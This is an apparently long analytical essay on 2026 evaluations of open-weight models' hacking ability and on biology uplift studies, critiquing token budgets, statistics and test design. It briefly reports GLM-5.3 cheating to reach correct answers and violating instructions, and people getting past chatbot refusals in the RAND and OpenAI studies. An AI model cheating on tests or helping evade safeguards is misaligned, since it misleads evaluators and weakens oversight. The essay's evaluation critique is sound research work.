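GLM-5.2 did worse when it had to carry out an attack from beginning to end. On The Last Ones, the 32-step range, it reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. In AISI's April report, Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps. Overall, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025. Results on AISI's other ranges were broadly similar.

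AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few ranges. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked the security skill for the next step or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

Irregular favours the second explanation. GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of long attack scenarios, although it often finished the reconnaissance or an early break-in. GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all did better. GLM-5.2 also solved nothing in FrontierCyber, where it inspected source code and built its own tools but never reached the goal. Irregular concluded that the model's techniques were sophisticated enough, but that it failed to sustain them over a long chain of dependent steps.

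The finding is convincing because AISI saw the same pattern, a strong start followed by a stall, on different targets. The score of zero alone would be weaker evidence, because on a small set it could be partly bad luck.

### A lag of four to seven months

AISI uses these matches to calculate a time lag, counting from the closed model's release to the release of the open model that performs like it. Opus 4.6 came out four months before GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 a little under seven. AISI therefore estimates that leading open-weight models trail by four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months it measured for models released between January and September 2025.

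The estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model in the report. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on narrow tasks, a lag of five months. On the range The Last Ones, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model for hacking even when it was new, so DeepSeek's lag on that range must be longer than seven months.

A lag in months also doesn't show how far the frontier has moved, so a model four months behind can be much less capable if those months included a large jump. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only about two months after releasing Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview earned more than two and a half times as much credit as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would reproduce that jump.

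Later models closed some of the distance, and GLM-5.2's failure on long attacks was not a lasting limit of open-weight models. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, scored above GLM-5.2 on the same tests, according to CAISI. Z.ai trained GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, specifically to find vulnerabilities, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as* (2026) reported in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, the ability that Anthropic had emphasised in Mythos Preview five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Irregular also recorded successes in multistage attacks when it tested GLM-5.3, and found that the model violated its instructions, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way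 to correct answers*.

AISI's figures may also slightly understate what GLM-5.2 can do. AISI says its setup "likely slightly underestimates" open models, because it made no special effort to find the prompts and settings that suit them. It gave every model the same number of tokens, although GLM-5.2's are cheaper. A full run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, so an attacker with a fixed budget could buy nearly twice as many tokens with GLM-5.2. The extra tokens might not help a model that has stalled, but the attacker could use them to start again.

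### Semgrep's 39% against 32%

Semgrep tested a narrower skill, searching real open-source applications for insecure direct object references (IDORs). These web flaws let a user reach somebody else's data by changing an identifier. They are hard to spot because the problem is a missing permission check rather than obviously dangerous code.

The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall in a single number:

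$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times \text{real flaws reported}}{\text{all reports} + \text{all flaws}}$$

Two models with the same F1 score can suit different users. Suppose a set of applications contains 20 IDORs. One model makes eight reports, of which six are correct, so its precision is 75%, its recall is 30%, and its F1 is 12/28, or 43%. Another makes 36 reports, of which 12 are correct, so its precision is 33%, its recall is 60%, and its F1 is 24/56, also 43%. A maintainer with little time would prefer the first model, and an attacker would probably prefer the second, since it finds twice as many flaws.

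Semgrep's headline comparison is 39% for GLM-5.2 against 32% for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The figure of 32% doesn't appear in Semgrep's table of results. It is close to the average of two rows in that table, one for Opus 4.6 and one labelled Opus 4.8/4.7:

| Model | Scaffold | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Semgrep's own pipeline | 61% |
| Opus 4.8 | Semgrep's own pipeline | 53% |
| GLM-5.2 | Simple harness | 39% |
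| Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 37% |
| Opus 4.8/4.7 | Claude Code | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 20% |

GLM-5.2's lead over Opus 4.6, the model that CAISI and AISI matched it with, is therefore two points. In the example of the bolder model, F1 would rise by 3.6 points if one more of the 36 reports were correct. Semgrep doesn't give the size of its dataset, but a two-point lead in a single run could easily be chance. Semgrep cautions that the result is "one task, one dataset, one run".

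The 11-point lead over the newer Claude models is harder to attribute to chance, but the scaffolds differed. Semgrep ran GLM-5.2 in a simple harness, with a prompt that included a search strategy and advice on what IDORs look like. The Claude models got the same prompt but ran in Claude Code. Semgrep's closing remarks nevertheless describe GLM-5.2 as beating models with the same prompt and harness. GPT-5.5's scaffold is less certain, since a note in the table marks Codex as an assumption.

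The same table shows how much a scaffold can matter. GPT-5.5 scored 20% in one scaffold and 61% in another. Semgrep's pipeline lists every place where an application accepts requests and then points the model at them, which removes most of the searching. Semgrep sells this pipeline, so it benefits from the finding, although Naptime produced similar jumps in 2024. Semgrep did not run GLM-5.2 in the pipeline or the Claude models in the simple harness. Either test would have shown whether GLM-5.2 is really better at this job.

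In other odd results, Opus 4.6 beat its newer relatives, and GPT-5.5 in Codex ranked below MiniMax M3 and Kimi K2.7 Code, which are also open-weight models like GLM-5.2. Yet GPT-5.5 solved far more of CAISI's capture-the-flag challenges than either GLM-5.2 or Opus 4.8. It seems that either finding missing permission checks is a separate skill from exploiting flaws, or the default coding tools are poorly suited to it. Either way, the test is not a good guide to general hacking ability.

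GLM-5.2 found IDORs for about $0.17 each, and a company can run it without sending its code to anyone else. For a security team that wants a cheap first search, these advantages may matter more than whether GLM-5.2 or Opus 4.6 would score higher if they were tested again.

### How a web-flaw test became a claim about Mythos

Semgrep's title suggested a comparison with Mythos, but its June test didn't include Mythos. The Journal's story reported Semgrep's result against Opus 4.8, according to extracts in Slashdot's *China's AI Matches Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Causing Worry Over US Restrictions*. The story also said that both GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 could match Mythos at finding bugs if given further instructions. Its opening sentence limited the claim to "some cybersecurity scenarios", but the headline omitted that limit.

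Mowshowitz, in *WSJ Article Claiming China Has Matched Anthropic Is Obvious Nonsense*, objected, as critics of Fort's FreeBSD test had, that recognising a flaw in hand-picked code is much easier than finding flaws unaided and combining them into working attacks, as Mythos could. Mowshowitz ran no tests, but CAISI's ExploitBench results later supported the point about building attacks. CAISI (2026) released them on 17 July, so readers of the Journal's June story had no official result to check it against.

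The other company test in the news was Graphistry's. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported that GLM-5.2 performed on par with leading American models, and that Graphistry called it the first open-weight model it would recommend for a "frontier-like" experience in cybersecurity. On Graphistry's test, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 tasks, the most of any open-weight model, and tied with some set-ups that used closed models. Claude Opus solved 35 in Graphistry's own scaffold, Louie.ai.

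Seven tasks out of 59 is a modest difference, and part of it may be due to Louie.ai. The test seems to have mainly involved investigating security incidents, which is defensive work. eWeek sensibly concluded that the two company tests support GLM-5.2 as an assistant for security analysis but do not show that it equals Mythos at building exploits or carrying out attacks.

### Lebovic's private scenarios

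Graphistry also suspected that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, a practice known as distillation. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. The White House had argued in a memorandum of 23 April 2026 that secretly distilled models appear comparable to the originals on selected benchmarks but lack their full ability. If that were true of GLM-5.2, its scores on public tests would overstate its ability.

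Lebovic had answered the memorandum the next day, two months before GLM-5.2 existed. Lebovic's test used GLM-5.1, which critics accused Z.ai of distilling from Opus 4.6. Both models were given ten scenarios based on unpublished vulnerabilities that Lebovic and colleagues had found. One of these vulnerabilities had allowed an attacker to take over accounts at a major American bank. To get full marks, a model had to find and exploit the flaw without help. Lebovic gave each model budgets of 5 million and 25 million tokens.

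GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, both outperformed Opus 4.6. The newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 outperformed GLM-5.1. Lebovic calls the test almost impossible to game, because the flaws are secret and an exploit either works or doesn't. That is a good answer to the charge that models memorise benchmarks. The large Qwen 3.5 model did badly on this test, though it had scored well on public ones.

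Even a secret test is subject to chance, though. Lebovic ran each model only once and called the benchmark a "vibes" evaluation. If two equally good models each had a 50% chance on every scenario, their totals out of ten would differ by three or more about 26% of the time. Every comparison also depends on the same run of Opus 4.6. If that run went badly, every rival would look better, which might help explain why even a Qwen model small enough to run on a laptop beat Opus 4.6 in some scenarios.

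In a follow-up four days later, *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, Lebovic described a cheaper way to get better results from open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than GLM-5.1 on the same scenarios but succeeded in different ones. Taking the better of the two models' results on each scenario produced a score that matched Opus 4.7. A full pass through the scenarios cost $3.57 with DeepSeek and $129.24 with Opus 4.7.

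Some of that gain would have come from any second attempt. Lebovic did not compare the pair with two runs of GLM-5.1, so the result does not show that the models complement each other. It is still relevant to official tests because they usually measure one model at a time, while an attacker who can tell when an exploit has worked has no reason to use only one.

Lebovic's view of GLM-5.2 came later and has much less evidence to support it. Lebovic said that GLM-5.2 was better than Opus 4.6 at security research, both anecdotally and on a held-out test, and that AISI's tests don't bring out the full abilities of unusual models like this one. The supporting link led to the April article, which has scores for GLM-5.1 but not for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 would plausibly do at least as well as GLM-5.1, but nobody can check how much better it is.

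Lebovic added that GLM-5.2 gets worse quickly as its context grows longer, although Z.ai had advertised reliable work with up to 1 million tokens of context. His observation fits what AISI and Irregular saw, since a long attack fills the context with commands and their results. A scaffold that regularly summarizes the record and lets the model continue from the summary might help, but AISI and Irregular may not have tried one.

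### The same comparison, the same kind of task

Sorting the results by comparison model and type of task removes most of the conflict:

| GLM-5.2 compared with | Short exploitation and capture-the-flag tasks | Finding IDORs | Long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Similar (CAISI, AISI, Irregular) | Two points ahead (Semgrep) | Behind (AISI, Irregular) |
| Opus 4.8 | Behind (CAISI) | 11 points ahead, in a different scaffold (Semgrep) | No result |

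Lebovic thinks GLM-5.2 is better than Opus 4.6 on short tasks, while the institutes think the two are about equal. This is the only disagreement about that comparison, and it is small. AISI concedes that it may have slightly underestimated GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.2 could be modestly better without contradicting anything the institutes published.

The results for Opus 4.8 point in opposite directions, but they measure different skills. Semgrep's test involved no exploitation, and CAISI's tests involved almost no searching for unknown flaws, so neither tester's results are a reason to reject the other's conclusions.

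The most important open question is why GLM-5.2 stalled on long attacks. If it got as far as Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones when using a scaffold that kept its working record short, AISI's estimate of the lag on whole attacks would shrink from seven months to about four.

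## Kimi K3: a dispute over the token budget

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026, a month after GLM-5.2 came out. The company promised to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested the model together in the week after its launch and concluded that it was much worse at hacking than the best American models. A practitioner objected that AISI's token limit had probably stopped the model too early.

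An official underestimate of Kimi K3's capabilities would have mattered more than usual because, as AISI had pointed out that month, developers can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

### The joint result

The assessment, published on 23 July under the joint name UK AISI / CAISI, relied on two tests. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in building attacks on known flaws, and The Last Ones is AISI's 32-step simulated network. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place.

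| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws turned into full code execution | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | – | Up to 7 of 10 |

The single complete run raises K3's average, and the other nine must have averaged about 15 steps. Still, the institutes concluded from that one run that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access. AISI had said much the same about Mythos Preview in April, after three complete runs.

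The institutes did not name the American models, as Shen (2026) also noted in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. These models were probably newer than Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had scored 57.2% and 40.7% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report the week before. OpenAI's figure of 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol is much closer to the average of 76.2%.

### How ExploitBench gives credit

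*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 real flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model receives a description of each flaw and the code change that repaired it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It can freely study, run and rebuild the faulty version, and submit any number of attempts. The grader runs each attempt on a clean copy with V8's normal defences on.

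Sixteen automatic checks measure progress, in five stages:

| Stage | Checks | What the model has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the code | 2 | Its input runs the part of the program that the repair changed |
| Triggering the flaw | 3 | The faulty version misbehaves and the repaired one doesn't |
| Control inside the sandbox | 4 | It can read and change memory within V8's fenced-off area |
| Control outside the sandbox | 5 | It can do so in the rest of the program's memory |
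| Taking over | 2 | It can redirect the program and run code of its choice |

Grading is automated, with no human or AI judge. To prove that it can read memory, for example, an attack has to return a random number that the grader has just hidden there. This makes cheating hard, because a model can't pass by claiming success or printing an expected answer.

K3 never got as far as running its own code, so its 32% doesn't mean that it built working attacks on a third of the flaws. If every check earned equal credit, a model that triggered all 41 flaws and got no further would score 5/16, or 31%, though K3 may have earned its credit differently.

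That was normal for a public model a few months earlier. Lee and Brumley reported in May that eight publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and caused crashes. Only GPT-5.5 achieved code execution, and it did so on one flaw, using OpenAI's own coding tool. Mythos Preview, which was not public, achieved code execution on 18 flaws in their main set-up.

### The objection and the reply

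The objection came from a commenter on a programming forum, presumably Lebovic, since they cited Lebovic's private hacking benchmark as their own work. The commenter thought AISI had underestimated K3, as it had GLM-5.2, because K3 uses a lot of tokens and had probably reached the 100-million-token limit well before its score levelled off.

The commenter also thought the limit was smaller than it sounded, because AISI counts cached text, meaning the earlier conversation that the model rereads at every step. Servers can store their processing of this text so that rereading it takes little computation. Since most of the tokens in a long run are reread text, the commenter considered AISI's 100 million tokens equivalent to about 5 million in other tests.

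In the commenter's experience, K3 was better than Opus 4.8 at finding and exploiting flaws but worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark post offered in support dates from April and has no results for K3.

Another commenter replied that counting cached text is the right method for tests like these, and that the comparison with the American models was still fair because every frontier model does better with more tokens.

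The objection and the official result conflict less than they appear to. If Sol was among the unnamed leaders, both sides rank K3 below it. They disagree about the size of the gap, and perhaps about whether K3 also trails Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% on ExploitBench in CAISI's earlier report, six points above K3's score in the later one. But GLM-5.2's score differs by three points between the two reports, so a six-point lead on a test of 41 flaws is weak evidence that Opus 4.8 is the better model.

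### What 100 million tokens allowed

The commenter seems to be right about how AISI counts tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's token budgets as covering everything the model reads and writes. It also describes a scaffold that replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary whenever the total passes 130,000 tokens.

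The figure of 5 million is plausible too. Suppose that a model handles 65,000 tokens at each step on average, and that 3,250 of these are new. A budget of 100 million then lasts for about 1,540 steps, in which the model handles 5 million new tokens. CAISI's weighted count, which heavily discounts repeated text, gives a similar answer. If the model wrote 2 million of the new tokens and read the other 3 million, the run would come to

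$$2 + (0.23 \times 3) + (0.02 \times 98) = 4.65 \text{ million weighted tokens}$$

A run that AISI counts as 100 million tokens could therefore count as less than 5 million under CAISI's method, so the token budgets in the two institutes' reports are not directly comparable.

However, counting cached text doesn't particularly disadvantage a model that uses many tokens. If a model produced twice as much new text, 6,500 tokens a step, its conversation would fill up faster and the scaffold would summarise more often, but the average length would stay near 65,000 tokens. The model would still get about 1,540 steps, while a limit of 5 million new tokens would cut that to 770.

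Even without summaries, the count of cached text is the more lenient one. If each step adds *a* tokens and the model rereads everything, *n* steps use about *an*²/2 tokens in total, so a budget *B* allows

$$n \approx \sqrt{\frac{2B}{a}}$$

Doubling *a* then reduces the number of steps by 29%, compared with 50% if only new tokens count. A wordy model could still do worse in other ways, for example if frequent summaries lose details needed later.

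The remaining complaint is simpler: 100 million tokens was too few for K3, however they were counted. This may be right. AISI's earlier work had shown large gains up to that limit, and the joint assessment gives K3's average only at the limit, so readers can't see whether it was still rising. The one complete run shows that the budget can be enough, but it doesn't show why the other nine runs fell short.

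The reply that every model gains from more tokens is true in general, and McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models reach higher scores at large budgets. But the gains needn't be equal. The leading models already averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps, so they could gain at most 3.5 more, while K3 could gain 15. A much larger budget might therefore close most of the gap on this range because the leading models had few steps left to gain. Someone defending a network would want to know that K3 could get that far, but the result wouldn't show that K3 could match those models on a harder network.

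### A different limit on ExploitBench

The token budget is a poor explanation for K3's other low score. Lee and Brumley limit each attempt to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one tool use. They avoided a cost limit because it would penalise models that reason at length, and a time limit because it would penalise models on slow servers. CAISI limited its test of GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench to 300 messages.

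The joint assessment doesn't state the limit for K3. If it was the usual one, cached text didn't count toward it and K3 could think at length within each turn, though it might still have run out of turns. Lee and Brumley tried coaching models partway through and running them in their developers' own tools. They concluded that such help could save time and money, but that the lack of it generally wasn't what held the models back.

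Zero successes on 41 flaws is also much firmer evidence than a few failed runs. If K3 had the same chance of code execution on every flaw, and that chance were above 8.6%, it would fail on all 41 less than 2.5% of the time. The leading models averaged 49%. The way AISI counted tokens almost certainly didn't cause K3's score of zero, though better prompts or tools might have raised it.

K3 might still be good at finding flaws, which was part of the commenter's claim. ExploitBench can't test that because it gives the model the flaw.

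### One success in ten

The result on The Last Ones is much less certain. An exact 95% interval for a success rate contains every rate that the observed result doesn't make implausible. For one success in ten, the upper end is the rate *p* at which a model would succeed once or not at all only 2.5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{10} + 10p(1-p)^9 = 0.025$$

This gives *p* = 44.5%. The lower end is the rate at which a model would succeed at least once only 2.5% of the time:

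$$1-(1-p)^{10} = 0.025$$

This gives 0.25%. The same method applied to the leading models' results gives these intervals:

| Complete runs | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 0.25% to 44.5% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26.2% to 87.8% |
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 34.8% to 93.3% |

K3 was probably less reliable than the two leaders, even though its interval overlaps with both of theirs. Two equally reliable models with 10 runs each would split seven successes six to one, or more unevenly, about 6% of the time. They would split eight successes seven to one, or more unevenly, about 2% of the time. The large difference in average steps also suggests that K3 was less reliable.

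The uncertainty matters more for judging what an attacker could do. A participant in the forum discussion argued that a patient attacker would gladly run a model repeatedly if it succeeded 10% of the time. If the success rate is exactly 10% and runs are independent, 22 runs give a 90% chance of at least one success. Reaching the same chance would take four runs at the top of K3's interval and about 900 at the bottom. Ten runs are too few to distinguish these cases. On a defended network, failed runs might also alert somebody.

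### A combined score from one test

The institutes also placed K3 on CAISI's combined cyber scale, where a 400-point increase means ten times the odds of solving a task. They gave K3 a wider margin of error than the other models because its score came from ExploitBench alone.

In the statistical model behind the scale, a task that a model has a chance *p* of solving contributes *p*(1 − *p*) units of information about its ability. The standard error is one over the square root of the total information. A task contributes most when *p* is 50%, and almost nothing when success or failure is nearly certain. Even if *p* were 50% for all 41 tasks, the total would be 10.25 and the standard error 0.31, which gives a 95% margin of about 106 points either way. Adding the 285 capture-the-flag challenges that CAISI used for GLM-5.2, under the same best-case assumption, would reduce the margin to about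 38 points. ExploitBench's partial credit changes the exact numbers but not the reason for the difference.

More tasks of the same kind would narrow the margin of error but would not fix the test's reliance on one program. All 41 flaws are in V8, so a model that happened to be weak on V8 would look weak at hacking in general. The institutes ran only a selection of tests because of how K3 was hosted before its weights came out.

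Practitioners' early impressions suggest that K3's ability did vary by task. Mowshowitz collected several in July in *On Kimi K3*. Malte Ubl found K3 similar to GPT-5.5 and a tier below Sol on DeepSec, a private security benchmark. The security researcher s1r1us was disappointed by its work on V8 exploits and on finding flaws generally, and ranked it below xAI's Grok 4.5 on most of their tests. None of this is strong evidence, but Ubl's result suggests that results on V8 flaws alone may understate K3's ability.

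### After the weights came out

AISI said in July that it would test K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once the weights were public. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The institutes updated their joint assessment on 12 August but added no retest, and neither seems to have published one since. A rerun with a larger token budget would have answered the objection most directly.

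The best later evidence is Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which reports tests on a copy of K3 that the company hosted itself. K3 was the first open-weight model to complete a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios that GLM-5.2 had failed. It recovered from failed approaches and kept track of long attacks much more reliably than GLM-5.2. But it solved nothing in FrontierCyber, which uses real targets, and Irregular judged that the best closed models still had a clear advantage. These results support the institutes' ranking, using different tasks. However, Irregular doesn't give K3's token budget, so its tests can't show how much a larger budget would help.

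The American government seems to have done little publicly with the July result beyond publishing it, four days before the weights were due. An August newsletter article, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, cited K3's failure to achieve code execution in that assessment as a sign that alarm over open-weight models might exceed the threat. The failure is good evidence about K3 and hardened browser code, but the same assessment also recorded a complete attack on a simulated company network.

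It was also a poor guide to the next models. By mid-August Axios was reporting that GLM-5.3 trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, among the models Z.ai had tested. K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026) reports that in November the testing company Vals found a DeepSeek model only slightly behind Daybreak, a restricted OpenAI model for cybersecurity. Moonshot, by contrast, announced in October that it had deliberately reduced the hacking ability of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). If that model scored low, testers would have to find out whether the ability was gone or only hard to elicit.

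## Biology on paper: a classroom exercise, controlled studies and expert tests

A biological attack requires someone to work in a laboratory, so biology testers have concentrated on uplift, which is how much a model helps a person, usually compared with having only the internet. The cheapest way to measure it is on paper, with specialists marking answers or plans written by people or models. In early 2024 such tests found no clear benefit from models. By 2026 they found a large benefit, but both the models and the tests had changed.

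### An hour at MIT

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a class at MIT in which students without scientific training investigated whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Three groups of three or four people spent an hour with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and several other chatbots. The chatbots named four viruses that scientists regard as potential pandemic threats, pointed to published methods, and suggested where a beginner might get materials and help. They refused only occasionally, and one group received no refusals.

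Soice and colleagues concluded that once scientists had convincingly identified a virus as able to cause a pandemic, chatbots would make it accessible to many people, including those with little laboratory experience. They based this on what each group reported at the end of the hour. They kept no detailed records and did not repeat the prompts, and they describe the work in their methods note as a qualitative classroom exercise. The students had already heard experts discuss biological risks, and some instructors worked in the groups, so the questions may have been better than a complete outsider's.

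A more serious weakness was that the exercise had no comparison group limited to the internet. The methods the chatbots pointed to were already public, and such a group might have found them in the same hour. The students could also use search engines on their own devices, so it is even harder to tell what the chatbots contributed.

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), from the same month, called it an open question whether models taught such topics better than a search engine, but gave reasons to expect that they eventually would. A model can combine many sources, adapt its explanation to a beginner, and raise points that the beginner would not have known to ask about.

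Soice and colleagues were more cautious in the body of their paper than in its conclusion. They wrote that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, mainly because little is publicly known about suitable viruses. This was the opinion of biosecurity specialists, and the exercise did not test it. The exercise did show that 2023 chatbots would readily discuss the subject and that their answers were accurate enough to worry specialists.

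### Two studies with a comparison group

RAND, an American research organisation, had 12 teams of three researchers play attackers in four invented scenarios (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*). In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a language model from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write an attack plan. The teams were not novices, since RAND wanted each to include somebody with biology experience and somebody who knew language models.

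Four biology specialists and four security specialists scored each plan from 1 to 9, for biological feasibility (*B*) and operational feasibility (*O*). RAND combined the two into a viability score:

$$V = \sqrt{B \times O}$$

This formula penalises a plan that is very weak in one respect. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations. Its viability score was 2.37, whereas an ordinary average would have been 2.88.

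Plans averaged 3.52 with the internet alone and 3.30 with a model. The p-value was 0.64, meaning a gap at least this large would arise by chance 64% of the time if the models had no effect. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not assist with planning a biological attack.

The 12 published scores give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points for the models' effect. The study is therefore good evidence against a two-point improvement, but it cannot exclude a half-point gain, even though the difference it found was not statistically significant. A gain of 0.8 points would have raised the average plan only to about 4.3, and RAND's scale describes a 4 as a plan with multiple flaws.

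These limits apply only to models from 2023 with their safeguards on. One of the two models refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the internet. The people seem to have mattered more than the models. RAND added three teams with different backgrounds, each with access to a model. Two had little experience of biology or language models and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, which was skilled at getting past refusals, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. RAND reviewed the logs and attributed that team's biology score mainly to careful reading of academic papers. That team's plan also did not go through the joint review, which had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

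The other study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), appeared the same month. It also objected that earlier work, including the MIT exercise, had shown that models share dangerous information, but not that they make it easier to get than the internet does. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone had up to five hours for five written tasks, covering the stages from the first idea to release. The graders did not know which answers came from people with GPT-4.

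On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised accuracy by an average of 0.88 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift". The study doesn't justify "at most", because OpenAI acknowledges that it could detect only very large effects. With 25 people in each group, a one-sided test at the usual 5% level needs a true difference of about 0.7 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of detecting it. OpenAI used a stricter test to adjust for multiple comparisons. It says the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure, without the adjustment.

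The biologists may have gained more than the students because they used a different version of GPT-4, rather than because of their expertise. OpenAI gave the biologists a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards.

OpenAI pointed out that statistical conventions are mainly meant to prevent false alarms, but in a test for dangerous abilities, missing a danger could do much more harm. In such a test, the largest effect that a study can't rule out is more useful to know than whether the result was significant. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither study should count as conclusive and that both were more useful for designing later studies.

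### The Virology Capabilities Test

The next influential test, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), measured the models' own knowledge. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit to which two organisers of the MIT exercise belonged, developed it with the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC, according to Chow's *Why AI models could help prevent—or cause—the next pandemic*. The questions are about fixing laboratory work that has gone wrong. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives results for a newer model, explains that virologists wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. Of the 279 questions, 172 require interpreting an image.

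SecureBio wanted the questions in its Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to have answers that nobody could simply look up. Ho and Berg (2025), who reviewed AI companies' biology tests for Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, say many of the questions depend on tacit knowledge, which practitioners pick up from experience and rarely write down. They consider the VCT much more informative about real risk than the other common question sets.

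Each virologist answered questions in their own speciality, with internet access but without language models or help from colleagues. They averaged 22.1%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model did better than 94% of them.

The virologists' low score partly reflects the marking. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it picks out every true statement and no false ones. Suppose that a question has six statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right is

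$$0.78^6 \approx 0.23$$

A model that judged each statement correctly 87% of the time would score about 43%. That would be nearly double the virologist's score, even though the model would be only nine percentage points more accurate on each statement.

Differences in questions and marking may also explain why the human average varies so much between reports. OpenAI uses 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, on which people average 40%. Even GPT-4o, by then an old model, beat that average. Anthropic used the all-or-nothing marking, which it calls the most challenging variant of the VCT and on which virologists scored 22.1%. It found that its older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already passed that score, so it considered the test saturated.

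Beating specialists in their own fields is impressive because a little knowledge of everything can't explain it. But a virologist whose experiment failed would normally ask colleagues and try again, and the test allowed neither.

### The safeguard decisions of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3. They included filters for conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tighter security for the model's parameters. Anthropic said it could not rule out that Opus 4 could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, obtain and use such a weapon, but it had not determined that the model needed the protections.

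The clearest evidence was a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used only the internet, and others also used a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans, giving the internet group an average of 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Every participant made at least one critical error.

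Anthropic measured uplift as the ratio of the two averages, which was 2.53 for Opus 4. It had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4 was below 2.8, but too close to it for Anthropic to rule out the danger. That caution was sensible, because when the lower average is small, a slight change in it changes the ratio a lot. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.86, above the threshold. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 points on either side of each average, so a three-point difference could easily be chance.

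Ho and Berg found the upper threshold puzzling. Five times 25% is 125%, so no model could reach it if marks are capped at 100%. Anthropic did not publish the marking scheme, so outsiders can't tell whether there is such a cap.

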